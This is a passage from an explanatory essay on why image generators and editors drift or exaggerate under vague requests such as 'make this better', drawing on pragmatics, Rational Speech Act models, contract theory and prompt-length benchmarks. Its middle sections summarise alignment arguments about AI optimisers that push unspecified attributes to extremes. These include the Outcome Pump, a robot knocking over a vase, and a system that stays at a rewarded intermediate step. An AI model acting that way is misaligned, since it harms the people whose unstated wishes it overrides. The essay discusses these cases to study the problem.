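Guidance can also make outputs more typical and more extreme at the same time. In Pfrommer and colleagues' analysis, stronger guidance moves outputs towards a prototype and exaggerates how they differ from images generated without the prompt. A hundred portraits can therefore look much alike and all be glossier than an ordinary photograph.

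### Repetition

A simple formula describes the kind of drift seen in the copy chains. If each round changes some quality by a fixed bias b plus a random error of typical size σ, then after n rounds the bias adds up to nb, while the random errors typically add up to only σ√n.

With a bias of b = 0.1 per round and a random error of σ = 0.5, the bias is invisible in a single round because the random error is five times as large. Both reach 2.5 after 25 rounds, and after 100 rounds the bias is 10 and the random error is 5. A user who says "make it more" each time deliberately increases b, but bias and random error accumulate in the same way when the instruction is to change nothing.

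*Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) defines an editor's bias as the change it makes when the prompt calls for no change. Many editors work on a compressed version of the picture, so the paper divides the bias into the part caused by the editing network and the part caused by compressing and restoring the picture.

The compression alone can do a lot of damage. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) tested this by compressing and restoring each of 179 pictures 25 times, without an editor or a prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a standard measure of fidelity fell by 12.48 decibels between rounds 5 and 25, so the squared error grew about 18-fold. Independent random errors would have made it grow fivefold and a constant bias 25-fold, so the result looks more like accumulated bias. With a modified method of compressing and restoring the pictures, the measure fell by only 0.57 decibels.

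The direction of the drift also points to bias, since purely random errors would not give each model its own direction. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) found that GPT-Image-1 tended to darken pictures over successive edits, while Qwen-Image-Edit produced over-exposed ones. Several other models stayed stable.

Better wording doesn't reliably stop the drift. In *Banana100* (2026), researchers had Google's Nano Banana Pro copy pictures up to 100 times. Telling the model in every prompt to remove noise did not preserve the pictures' quality.

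Drift also occurs without guidance during generation. Dorfman and colleagues ran a 15-step editing sequence on FLUX.2 Klein, which makes a picture in four steps without guidance. Ten of the 15 instructions were "keep the image as is", but the picture still lost fine detail and developed a strong colour shift. They attribute this to editing models learning from clean pictures and then working on their own slightly flawed outputs. When they trained the model on its own outputs, the damage fell substantially.

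The simple formula is inaccurate if the bias changes from round to round. The bias may grow as the picture becomes less like anything in the training data, or shrink as the picture approaches the model's usual style. If each round closed a tenth of the remaining distance to that style, about a third of the distance would be left after ten rounds and almost none after 50, so the drift would nearly stop.

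### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different, so experiments can separate them if they change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | w, with the same model, prompt and starting noise | The exaggeration grows with w | Pfrommer and colleagues did this for new pictures, not for vague edits |
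| Preference training | The amount of training or the choice of judges, at a fixed w | The exaggeration grows with training, or changes direction with the judges | Mannering and colleagues did this for attractiveness in faces |
| Pull of the typical | The user's original picture | Originals that are too dim and too bright both move towards the same middle | None of the studies above |
| Repetition | The number of rounds | The change grows with each round, even when the instruction is to change nothing | *Déjà-VAE* and Dorfman and colleagues did this |

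We still lack an experiment that varies guidance and preference training together and measures how much "make this better" changes a photograph. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) comes close. It reports results for the image model SDXL after 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of preference training, each at a range of guidance weights. Scores generally improved up to a weight of about 6 and then fell. But the scores came mostly from preference models, which may rate a picture highly because it is exaggerated.

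Prompt rewriting could also spoil such an experiment, because the extra drama might come from words the system added. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) deals with this by turning off the rewriters of five open models, then testing the same prompts with and without rewriting. It studies a different fault, in which a generator draws something the prompt mentions but doesn't call for. On one type of prompt, Qwen-Image's official rewriter raised that model's error rate from 64% to 81%.

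Users of a commercial product can't change w or undo the preference training, but they can test whether the system pulls images toward the typical. They could make one copy of a photograph too dark and another too bright, then send each copy several times, always in a fresh conversation, with the words "make this better". If the dark copies come back brighter and the bright ones darker, the system is moving images toward a particular brightness, as a competent human retoucher would. If both come back brighter, it is brightening images regardless of how bright they were to begin with.

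## Theories of incomplete instructions

A good retoucher who gets a dim photograph of two children and the words "make this better" will probably brighten the faces without reshaping the noses, though the instruction mentions neither. Linguists treat this as ordinary conversation, in which the listener works out what the speaker probably meant. Some AI researchers worry more about powerful systems that pursue a stated goal and ruin whatever it left out. Economists and legal scholars study contracts, which leave out a great deal and mostly work anyway. Little of this work was about image generators, and parts of it don't apply well to them.

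### What "better" leaves out

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative effort guided by four maxims. People expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), to say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), to be relevant (relation), and to be clear and brief (manner). Because listeners rely on these maxims, a speaker can convey something without saying it. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison and may infer that the friend is dishonest, though the speaker never said so.

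Grice wrote his maxims for exchanging information and noted that they would have to be broadened to cover directing other people's actions. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects her helper to hand her four, not two or six. A photo edit should likewise be the right size. The helper can count the empty holes, but a request like "Make this better" doesn't indicate how large the edit should be.

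The grammar of comparatives explains part of the difficulty. Kennedy (2004), in *Comparatives, Semantics of*, sets out an analysis in which an adjective such as "large" places things on a scale that has a dimension (here, size) and an order. "Titan is larger than Hyperion", a sentence about two of Saturn's moons, is true if Titan is further up the scale than Hyperion, whether or not Titan is large. Any difference is enough unless the speaker adds an amount, as in "two inches taller". So an editor could satisfy "make this brighter" by raising the brightness one level out of 255, and the picture could still be too dark to see.

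Unlike "brighter", "better" doesn't name a dimension, because "good" is what D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a multidimensional adjective. They explain the idea with "healthy". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on how each of them is doing in several respects. Similarly, a portrait can become sharper but look less like the person. Whether that makes it better depends on how much each quality matters, which the word "better" doesn't specify.

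Some scales also have no end. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) distinguishes these open scales from closed ones. *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes* illustrates a simple test, which is whether the adjective sounds right after "perfectly". A glass can be perfectly full, so requests for a fuller glass reach a limit at the brim, but nobody is perfectly tall. Ramen doesn't seem to have a maximum spiciness either, which is how requests for a spicier bowl led to an image of one firing beams into space.

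It is less clear what kind of scale "good" has. In *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, Faroldi and Soria Ruiz found that words such as "good" and "cruel" don't fit neatly into the usual categories of scale. They were studying moral goodness, but it is also hard to name the point at which a family photograph becomes perfectly good.

A comparative permits large and small changes alike, so the listener needs some other way to choose.

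### Guessing what the speaker meant

Rational Speech Act models turn Grice's idea into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe a listener who reasons about why the speaker chose these words rather than others. For a request, the rule is:

P(intent | words) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent)

P(intent) is the prior, how common each intention is before anyone speaks. P(words | intent) is the probability that someone with that intention would use these words.

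Scontras and colleagues illustrate the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can use only one word to pick out an object and says "blue", which literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the simplest version of the model, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" a third of the time, while one who means the blue square says it half the time. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

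Here is the same calculation for the holiday photograph, with invented numbers:

| What the parent wants | Prior | Chance of saying "make this better" | Prior × chance | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the exposure | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Retouch the faces | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Restyle the picture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Someone who wants a photograph restyled is unlikely to use these words, because people who want a watercolour usually ask for one. A retoucher who acts on the most probable reading will fix the exposure every time, but a generator that samples readings in proportion to their probabilities will restyle about one photograph in 26, even though its probability estimates are correct.

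The answer also depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker. Suppose the listener thinks that anyone who wanted a brighter picture would have said "brighter", just as someone who wanted the circle would have said "circle". The 0.7 in the table might then fall to 0.1. The three probabilities would become 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, making retouching the faces the best guess. Grice's reasoning can therefore lead a listener to choose the bolder edit.

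That inference is reasonable if the request comes from a professional photographer, but poor if it comes from a parent who can see that something is wrong with the picture without knowing what. Scontras and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "John ate some of the pizza". The sentence normally suggests that he left some, but that inference is much weaker if the speaker has seen only a plate with crumbs on it, because she doesn't know whether any pizza is left.

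A weight that is heavy for a backpack isn't heavy for an elephant, so the listener in these models infers the threshold for "heavy" along with the speaker's meaning. Repeated requests are also evidence of where a threshold lies. When a ramen fan asks for a spicier bowl for the fifth time, the listener should conclude that "spicy enough" is well above the fourth bowl. A second "make this better" is harder to interpret, because the first edit may have been too small or may have changed the wrong thing. If it changed the wrong thing, a listener who assumes it was too small will make the result worse.

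Extra words can also mislead. Grice thought a maxim against giving too much information might be unnecessary, but he noted that hearers may look for a particular point in the excess. If the parent mentions that the dog was asleep in the kitchen, a listener may reasonably wonder whether the dog belongs in the picture.

The standard model has trouble with figures of speech because, as *(RSA)^2* (2025) explains, it gives zero probability to any reading that conflicts with the literal meaning. If someone says that a coffee cost a million dollars, the model has to take the price literally. Scontras and colleagues describe an extension in which the speaker may be conveying a feeling instead of a price, so the listener concludes that the coffee was expensive and the speaker is annoyed. In *(RSA)^2*, the listener directly considers which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using. A generator needs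 a similar method to recognize that a user who asks for a coffee "hotter than the sun" may just want more steam.

Generators don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but a model trained on enough requests and the edits people wanted could behave much as if it did. However, its prior comes from its training, not from this family. If dramatic before-and-after pictures dominate the training examples, the priors might be 0.2 for exposure, 0.3 for retouching and 0.5 for restyling. Applying the same reasoning to these priors, with the original chances of saying "make this better", raises the probability of a restyle from 0.04 to 0.30, which is too high for this family.

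### Wishes with something missing

A listener who misjudges a request is at least trying to give the speaker what she wants. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary machine with no such aim, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in yourself, so you use the pump. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set the goal as her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body out at great speed, which meets the goal because she is now very far from the centre.

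If you reword the wish to rule out explosions, your mother could fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. If you also rule out falls, you still have to cover burns, trauma and whether the family dog may die in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The original wish sounds safe because a human rescuer would need none of these exceptions, since blowing up the building would never occur to her.

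A list of things to preserve can grow in the same way. The parent asks the editor to keep the children's eyes, then their skin, then the sofa, and the editor then changes the dog, which wasn't on the list.

Russell makes a more general version of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

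In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could give up a little of that attribute to gain more of something in the objective. That minimum might be tolerable, but by the main theorem, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to meet this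 requirement under some further technical conditions.

Suppose an editor controls sharpness, s, and likeness to the real child, l, and the parent's utility is:

U = ln s + ln l, where s + l can't exceed 10

Sharpness and likeness compete because a blurry photograph records limited detail. To sharpen it beyond that, the editor has to invent eyelashes and pores, which may not match the child's. Suppose the original has a sharpness of 2 and a likeness of 5, and likeness can't go below 0.1.

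| Picture | Sharpness | Likeness | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| Sharpened as far as possible at no cost to likeness | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| Sharpened further | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Sharpness at its maximum | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The even split in the second row is the best possible result. An editor told only to maximise sharpness goes past it until the child is unrecognisable. If likeness could fall to 0.01 instead, the utility in the last row would be −2.30, and it would fall without limit as the minimum likeness approached zero. If likeness could not fall below 4, the editor would stop at a utility of 3.18, close to the best result and much better than the original.

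Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined ways to avoid the loss. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective makes the person better off. In the example, an editor that keeps likeness at 5 will stop at the even split. This is a theoretical reason to include an instruction such as "change nothing else".

A robot will have difficulty holding everything else constant if it can't identify what that includes. Photo-editing software has an easier task because it can compare its result with the original. But brightening a face changes every pixel in it, so the software can't preserve everything else simply by leaving the other pixels unchanged. It still has to distinguish the lighting, which may change, from features such as the shape of the nose, which must stay the same.

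The person can also revise the objective along the way. At the start of the example, a small gain in sharpness is worth 0.5 per unit to the parent and a small gain in likeness only 0.2, so "sharper" is the right request. At the even split they are worth the same, and after that the parent should stop asking for sharpness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works if the robot doesn't sacrifice anything needlessly and moves slowly enough for the person to react. An image generator may not meet the second condition, because it can go from a sharpness of 2 to 9.9 in one edit without showing the parent anything in between.

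Listing the right goal isn't always enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that receives a large reward, M, for reaching its final goal, but whose objective mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for an intermediate step. After reaching the final goal, the system has to wait a long time for another chance, so it collects more reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. The parent wants sharpness only so that the children can be recognised, and a reason such as "so their grandmother can see who's who" makes that clear. Getting stuck at an intermediate step is a bigger concern for agents, which work over many steps, than for a generator that makes one picture.

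### Why generators aren't genies

An image generator is a poor match for the Outcome Pump because it samples one picture from a learned distribution instead of searching every possible picture for the sharpest one. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Russell's claim is likely to hold if a system pushes some variables to unusual values, but may not if the variables only have to be plausible. A generator mostly produces plausible pictures. When someone asks for a picture of a mother leaving a burning building, the generator draws on what it learned about rescues, nearly all of which involves firefighters, ladders and blankets.

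When a prompt omits a detail, the generator usually fills it in with a typical value instead of an extreme one. This is fine for the colour of a blanket, but for a person's likeness a typical value can be nearly as bad as an extreme one, because the resulting face isn't theirs. Rona Wang's AI headshot, for example, showed a plausible professional with no extreme features, but the face wasn't hers.

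The omitted-attributes theorem applies more directly to training, because preference training optimises a score that can leave out whether the portrait looks like the person who uploaded it. But the theorem describes a system that raises its score without restraint, and preference training usually limits the damage by penalising movement away from the original model.

In a note he added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to the view that modern models' understanding of what people want refutes his argument. He wrote that the essay concerns what a system would have to value, not what it could predict or understand. The distinction matters for generators too. A chatbot may be able to explain that a parent wouldn't want the children's noses changed, and the image model attached to it may change them anyway.

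Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, accepts that people can't fully state what they value. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would treat "make this better" as evidence of what the parent wants, not as the whole goal. In this it resembles the listener in the Rational Speech Act models, who could also ask the parent when there is too little evidence.

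### Contracts and shared norms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the study of contracts in economics and law. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers long ago stopped expecting contracts to be complete, because people can't foresee every situation, some conditions are hard to describe or check, and drafting takes time. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

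Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then. People do this with pictures too. The parent may have no opinion about how much of the tree's glow to keep until they see a brighter version.

Contracts work despite their gaps because the parties share a society. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A human mover with an equally short contract walks around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

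Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's instructions wouldn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what should happen if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients. Most people would then sacrifice the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will make them worse. No fixed rule covers all these cases, so they argue that an AI system must be able to infer the norms of the people around it.

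They also take a warning from economics about specifying only part of a job. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can be better. A prompt with nine exact specifications for sharpness and none for likeness might similarly produce a sharp image with a poor likeness. But the theory is about paid workers, so its application to generators is a hypothesis that needs testing.

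Generators have learned many norms from human pictures and text. They put icing on wedding cakes and roofs on houses without being asked, which is the best reason to doubt that a prompt has to be complete. A photographer who changed a client's eye colour would lose the client. A generator has no such stake in the outcome, so it will follow the norm against such changes only as far as its training has instilled it.

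A model may also have learned the norms of a culture other than the user's. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tested image models on prompts from different cultures. Judges with relevant backgrounds checked the images for what each prompt stated and what it only implied in its cultural context. Across countries, the models failed to meet cultural expectations 44% of the time. Some of those failures involved things the prompt had stated outright, so the figure doesn't measure missing norms alone.

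A prompt often has no single right answer to check the output against. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore counts a picture as culturally appropriate if its details are broadly plausible for the prompt and its setting. This standard is sensible for a picture of a wedding in general, but too weak for a picture of a particular couple's wedding, which can be plausible in every detail and still show the wrong ceremony.

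A family's norms may differ from the usual ones. Suppose one of the children on the sofa has just lost a front tooth. Portrait retouching often tidies up smiles, so a generator might fill the gap, and the grandmother would lose the one detail that dates the picture to that winter. The parties to a contract can override an implied term by writing down something different, and the parent can do the same by writing "keep the missing tooth". On this view, the parent should mention only the wishes that differ from the usual ones and leave the rest to the generator.

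That advice assumes the parent knows what the generator will do by default. The mover and her employer both know in advance roughly what their neighbours would think of breaking a vase. But the parent may not know that a generator tends to fill gaps in teeth until the picture comes back with a full set.

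## Experiments with short and long image prompts

A parent can discover some of a generator's defaults by sending the same prompt several times. Any detail that the prompt doesn't mention but that stays the same in every picture is probably a default. Researchers study prompt length in much the same way. They take a short and a long version of a prompt, generate several pictures from each, and measure how much the pictures differ and how many of the requested details they contain.

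### Six pictures from one prompt

For *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) built LPD-Bench, a collection of 1,000 long prompts. A language model wrote 40 for each of 25 photographic themes, such as food, fashion and seascapes. Each prompt describes a scene's content, arrangement and style in 250 to 450 words. The researchers generated six pictures from each prompt, each from different random noise. They repeated this with only the first sentence of each prompt, and again with only the first three sentences.

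They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of pictures, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Dividing the table by the number of pictures gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that one distinct kind of picture accounts for. The score is:

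Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Six pictures score 1 if they are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. The score rises to 6 if they have nothing in common, because all six eigenvalues are then 1/6. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 2.05, and at 0.94 it is 1.32.

Longer prompts gave lower scores in every model that Ruan and colleagues compared. These are the results for the full prompts:

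| Model | Vendi Score (Inception) | Vendi Score (DINOv3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.14 | 1.92 | 76% |
| FLUX.1 Krea Dev | 1.92 | 1.71 | 84% |
| CogView4 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 80% |
| Qwen-Image | 1.73 | 1.32 | 87% |

The similarities came from two image-recognition networks, Inception and DINOv3. The last column is the average probability that a third AI model gave to "yes" when asked whether a requested detail was in the picture. With either network, six pictures from Qwen-Image amounted to fewer than two different ones. Qwen-Image was also the most accurate model, while Stable Diffusion was the least accurate and most varied.

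Ruan and colleagues report that models that build a picture token by token were consistently more varied, which might be expected because they make a new random choice at each token. Their figures are less clear, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion model, produced more varied images than three of the four token-by-token models on both measures.

Ruan and colleagues also tested prompts of five and seven sentences, and found that the variety of images fell quickly over the first few sentences and then levelled off. They suggest that later sentences often overlap with earlier ones, so they rule out fewer additional pictures.

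Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, found the same pattern with shorter prompts. For most of the Stable Diffusion models they tested, variety stopped falling at about 30 words. They offer a different explanation, that the models may not follow all the extra details. Accuracy kept falling as the prompts grew, and a detail that a model ignores can't narrow the results. Checking whether the details in a prompt's last few sentences appear in the pictures would help separate the two explanations.

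### Why extra detail usually reduces variety

Ruan and colleagues explain the loss of variety with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Let X be the picture, c the short prompt and u the extra detail. Then:

H(X | c, u) = H(X | c) − I(X; u | c)

H is the entropy, and I is the mutual information, the average amount that the extra detail reveals about the picture. Mutual information is never negative, so adding the detail can't increase the entropy.

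Adding detail to a prompt reduces variety only on average, and a detail that rules out the model's default can increase it. Suppose that, given the prompt "a wedding cake", a model makes the icing white 90% of the time, pink 5% and blue 5%. The entropy of the icing colour is 0.57 bits. Adding "white icing" reduces it to 0, but adding "coloured icing" raises it to 1 bit, because pink and blue are now equally likely. If users ask for white icing 90% of the time and coloured icing 10% of the time, matching the model's own frequencies, the average entropy is 0.1 bits, which is still lower than without the added detail.

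The argument also assumes that the long prompt consistently narrows the range of images the model produces from the short one. A neural network isn't guaranteed to behave this way, so the experiment is worth doing.

The inequality also doesn't show which features will become more alike. In one example from FLUX.1 Krea Dev, a longer prompt added details such as soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown. The hairstyles and backgrounds also became more similar, although the prompt didn't specify them. The model may have learned that silk gowns usually go with certain hairstyles.

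Another possible cause is the style of the prompts. The instructions for writing LPD-Bench required every prompt to include style terms and "quality boosters", such as signs of professional work. One prompt about a vintage motorcycle ends by calling the picture suitable for a professional gallery display. Cutting a prompt to its first sentence probably removes most of this language along with the factual details, so the test can't separate their effects. Long prompts without the style terms and quality boosters would be a useful comparison.

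Users often add a detail to reduce variety. A parent who asks for "both faces easy to see" wants that in all six pictures, and won't mind if the pictures are nearly identical as long as they are good. A baker looking for wedding cake ideas has more reason to complain about six similar cakes. Reduced variety is also a problem when it affects something the user didn't choose. Someone who describes a gown and gets the same hairstyle six times may never learn that the model could have drawn another one.

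Real photographs also become less varied as their captions become more specific. Zhang, Courville and colleagues compared generated pictures with sets of real ones that matched the same captions. For web captions with a median length of one to eight words, both became less varied as the captions got longer. The generated pictures were less varied than the real ones, and the gap was slightly larger when the captions were very short.

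A short prompt allows variety, but the model may not produce it. *GRADE* (2024) tested 12 older image models and found at least one default behaviour in 87% to 97% of the single-prompt cases, depending on the model.

Users don't have to write shorter prompts to regain variety in the images. Zhang, Courville and colleagues had a language model expand each short caption to at most 30 words, with a different expansion for every picture. The resulting images could be more varied than the real photographs and scored higher for visual appeal, but they matched the original captions less well.

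Rewriting worked much worse on prompts that were already long. When Ruan and colleagues had a language model rephrase the LPD-Bench prompts, Qwen-Image's DINOv3 score for variety rose from 1.32 to 4.09, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 42%. Much of the added variety evidently came from images that didn't follow the original prompt. Their own method, which makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, raised the score only to 1.49, with an accuracy of 85%.

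### How many details survive

*DETAILMASTER* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately image models followed 4,116 prompts with an average length of about 285 tokens. The prompts began as human-written captions of real photographs, and AI models added details that the captions had left out. After an image model drew a picture from a prompt, another AI model checked which details were right. The table gives the percentage of details that each of five image models got right.

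| Detail | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | GPT Image-1 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of objects | 24 | 51 | 51 | 59 | 58 |
| Attributes of animals | 30 | 46 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| Attributes of people | 17 | 35 | 39 | 40 | 36 |
| Positions in the picture | 11 | 42 | 47 | 54 | 46 |
| Relationships between things | 10 | 47 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| Background | 28 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
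| Lighting | 68 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Style | 69 | 95 | 96 | 98 | 98 |

SDXL did badly partly because its text encoder processes only the first 77 tokens of a prompt. The newer models almost always got the lighting and style right but had much more trouble with people and positions. One reason is that a style applies to the whole picture, whereas a blue shirt has to go on a particular person.

Jiao and colleagues also divided the prompts into five groups by length, from under 250 tokens to over 400. Accuracy on attributes, positions and relationships tended to fall with length in all ten models in their main comparison. However, the longest prompts described different, and probably busier, scenes than the shortest. The *DETAILMASTER* result therefore shows that models have trouble with long, crowded descriptions, but not that adding words to a particular request would make it fail. Ruan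 and colleagues isolated the effect of the extra text better by shortening the same prompts.

A lower percentage can also come with more correct details in total. A model that gets 60% of 10 details right includes six of them in the picture, while one that gets 50% of 20 right includes 10. This is better for someone who wants the richest possible scene. But for someone who cares about only three of the details, the other 17 may have lowered the chance of getting those three.

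### The right detail on the wrong thing

Attribute binding means attaching each property to the thing it belongs to. A picture of "a red cup beside a blue plate" needs both colours on the right objects. If the plate comes out red, the colour has leaked from the cup. A long prompt allows many more such mistakes because every new object has its own colours, materials or clothing.

Jiao and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to leakage. To separate leakage from missing objects, they also scored attributes for only the people, animals and objects that the checking model could find in the picture. On this measure, GPT Image-1 got 92% of object attributes and 94% of person attributes right. Accuracy on this measure still fell as prompts got longer.

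Those high scores suggest that missing people caused more of the errors than misplaced attributes did. GPT Image-1 got 94% of attributes right for the people the checker found, but only 40% overall, so only about 43% of the requested attributes (40/94) belonged to people the checker found. But the checker may also count people as missing when their attributes are badly wrong, so some of the apparent omissions may be severe binding errors.

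The overall percentages depend heavily on the checker. When Jiao and colleagues replaced it with InternVL3-9B, a more lenient model, GPT Image-1's score rose from 48% to 84% for animals and from 63% to 83% for relationships. The two checkers ranked the image models in nearly the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than any claim that current models get about half the details right.

LPD-Bench has the opposite weakness, because the correct answer to every question is "yes", so a lenient checker gives high scores. Even so, all four main models scored lowest on questions about spatial arrangement, between 68% and 78%. Positions were also the hardest category on average in *DETAILMASTER*.

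Many of the position errors reflect the models' defaults. For example, a prompt might put traffic lights low in the picture, but photographs usually show them near the top. The models also tended to put things in the middle even when the prompt specified the left or right.

Nano Banana 2, a Google model from February 2026, still had this problem. Jiao and colleagues found that the model often arranged things as they would appear in a real photograph, tilted the camera, or zoomed out until the main subjects were small. If the prompt described several identical objects, it sometimes drew too many and divided the described features among them.

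Nano Banana 2 scored lower for positions than GPT Image-1, an older OpenAI model. Jiao and colleagues suggest that recent research may have neglected long prompts, but a comparison of two companies' models is weak evidence for this. From Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to Nano Banana 2, scores rose from 51% to 62% for relationships and from 45% to 46% for positions. The test didn't include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 models.

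Jiao and colleagues also tested whether reading more tokens is enough. They trained four versions of SDXL, with a limit of 77 or 512 tokens and with short or long training prompts:

| Version of SDXL | Attributes of objects | Relationships | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 tokens, short training prompts | 24% | 8% | 47% |
| 512 tokens, short training prompts | 25% | 10% | 66% |
| 77 tokens, long training prompts | 27% | 11% | 54% |
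| 512 tokens, long training prompts | 31% | 13% | 70% |

They conclude that training on long prompts matters more than raising the token limit. The training helped more with objects and slightly more with relationships, but the higher limit helped more with style. The old model did best with both changes, but it was still poor at long prompts, getting only 13% of relationships right.

### One football picture per setting

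A model may also do better on an open-ended prompt if it plans the picture before drawing it. OpenAI made the paper-cut football pictures described earlier to demonstrate a planning setting called complexity. It made one picture each at low, medium and high complexity, using the same prompt, picture size and quality setting. Only the high-complexity picture had the big sign in the stands.

That could easily happen by chance. Suppose complexity has no effect and the sign appears in the stands in one picture out of three. About 15% of the time, the high-complexity picture would be the only one of the three with the sign there. Exactly one of the three pictures, at any setting, would have it there 44% of the time. A crowded stadium also has dozens of other details that could differ, from the trophy to the shirts, so a viewer is almost certain to find some difference between the three.

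Ten pictures per setting would be much more informative. If the sign were in the stands in nine of the ten high-complexity pictures and three of the ten low-complexity ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in favour of high complexity only about once in 100 tries. OpenAI's guide similarly advises developers to repeat each request and count how often the result meets their needs.

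According to the guide, extra planning may make little visible difference when the prompt already sets the layout, text and style. This is plausible, because such a prompt leaves less to plan. A good test would use an open-ended and a detailed version of the football prompt, with ten pictures of each at low and high complexity. If the guide is right, the complexity setting should make a bigger difference to the open-ended version.

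### Edits that change too much

OpenAI recommends starting with low complexity when editing a single detail, then checking that the rest of the image is intact. One of its examples is a photograph of a kitchen with a red circle around a striped vase. The prompt tells the model to make the vase solid cobalt blue and leave its shape, the dried stems and the rest of the kitchen unchanged. GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and the smaller, faster Flare both made the vase blue, kept the stems and removed the circle. The guide leaves readers to check the rest of the kitchen for unwanted changes.

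Over-editing is fairly easy to measure in the vase example, because almost nothing outside the circle should change except the vase's reflections. But a user who asks an editor to "make this better" might want a brighter face and not a slimmer one. A test of vague edits therefore has to score wanted and unwanted changes separately, so that an editor can't do well by returning the original image.

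Specific requests don't prevent over-editing either, as the lightened skin in Seo and colleagues' portraits showed. To find out how much vagueness adds to the problem, an experimenter would need to edit the same photograph with different wordings. For the holiday portrait, these could be:

| Prompt | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| "Make this better" | What the editor changes by default |
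| The same, plus "both faces easy to see" | Whether a clear outcome reduces unrelated changes |
| The same, plus "keep their features, the clothes and the room" | Whether the constraint prevents unwanted changes or all changes |
| All three | Whether the editor can fix the faces and leave the rest alone |

Twenty results for each prompt would give a rough idea of how often the editor goes wrong. The parent could judge whether the children still look like themselves, and people who hadn't seen the prompts could judge whether the faces were easy to see. The experimenter could then feed each result back into the editor for four more edits to check for drift.

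### When the models write the prompts

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a model that writes captions. A person wrote only the first prompt. The generator drew a picture, the other model described it, and the description became the next prompt.

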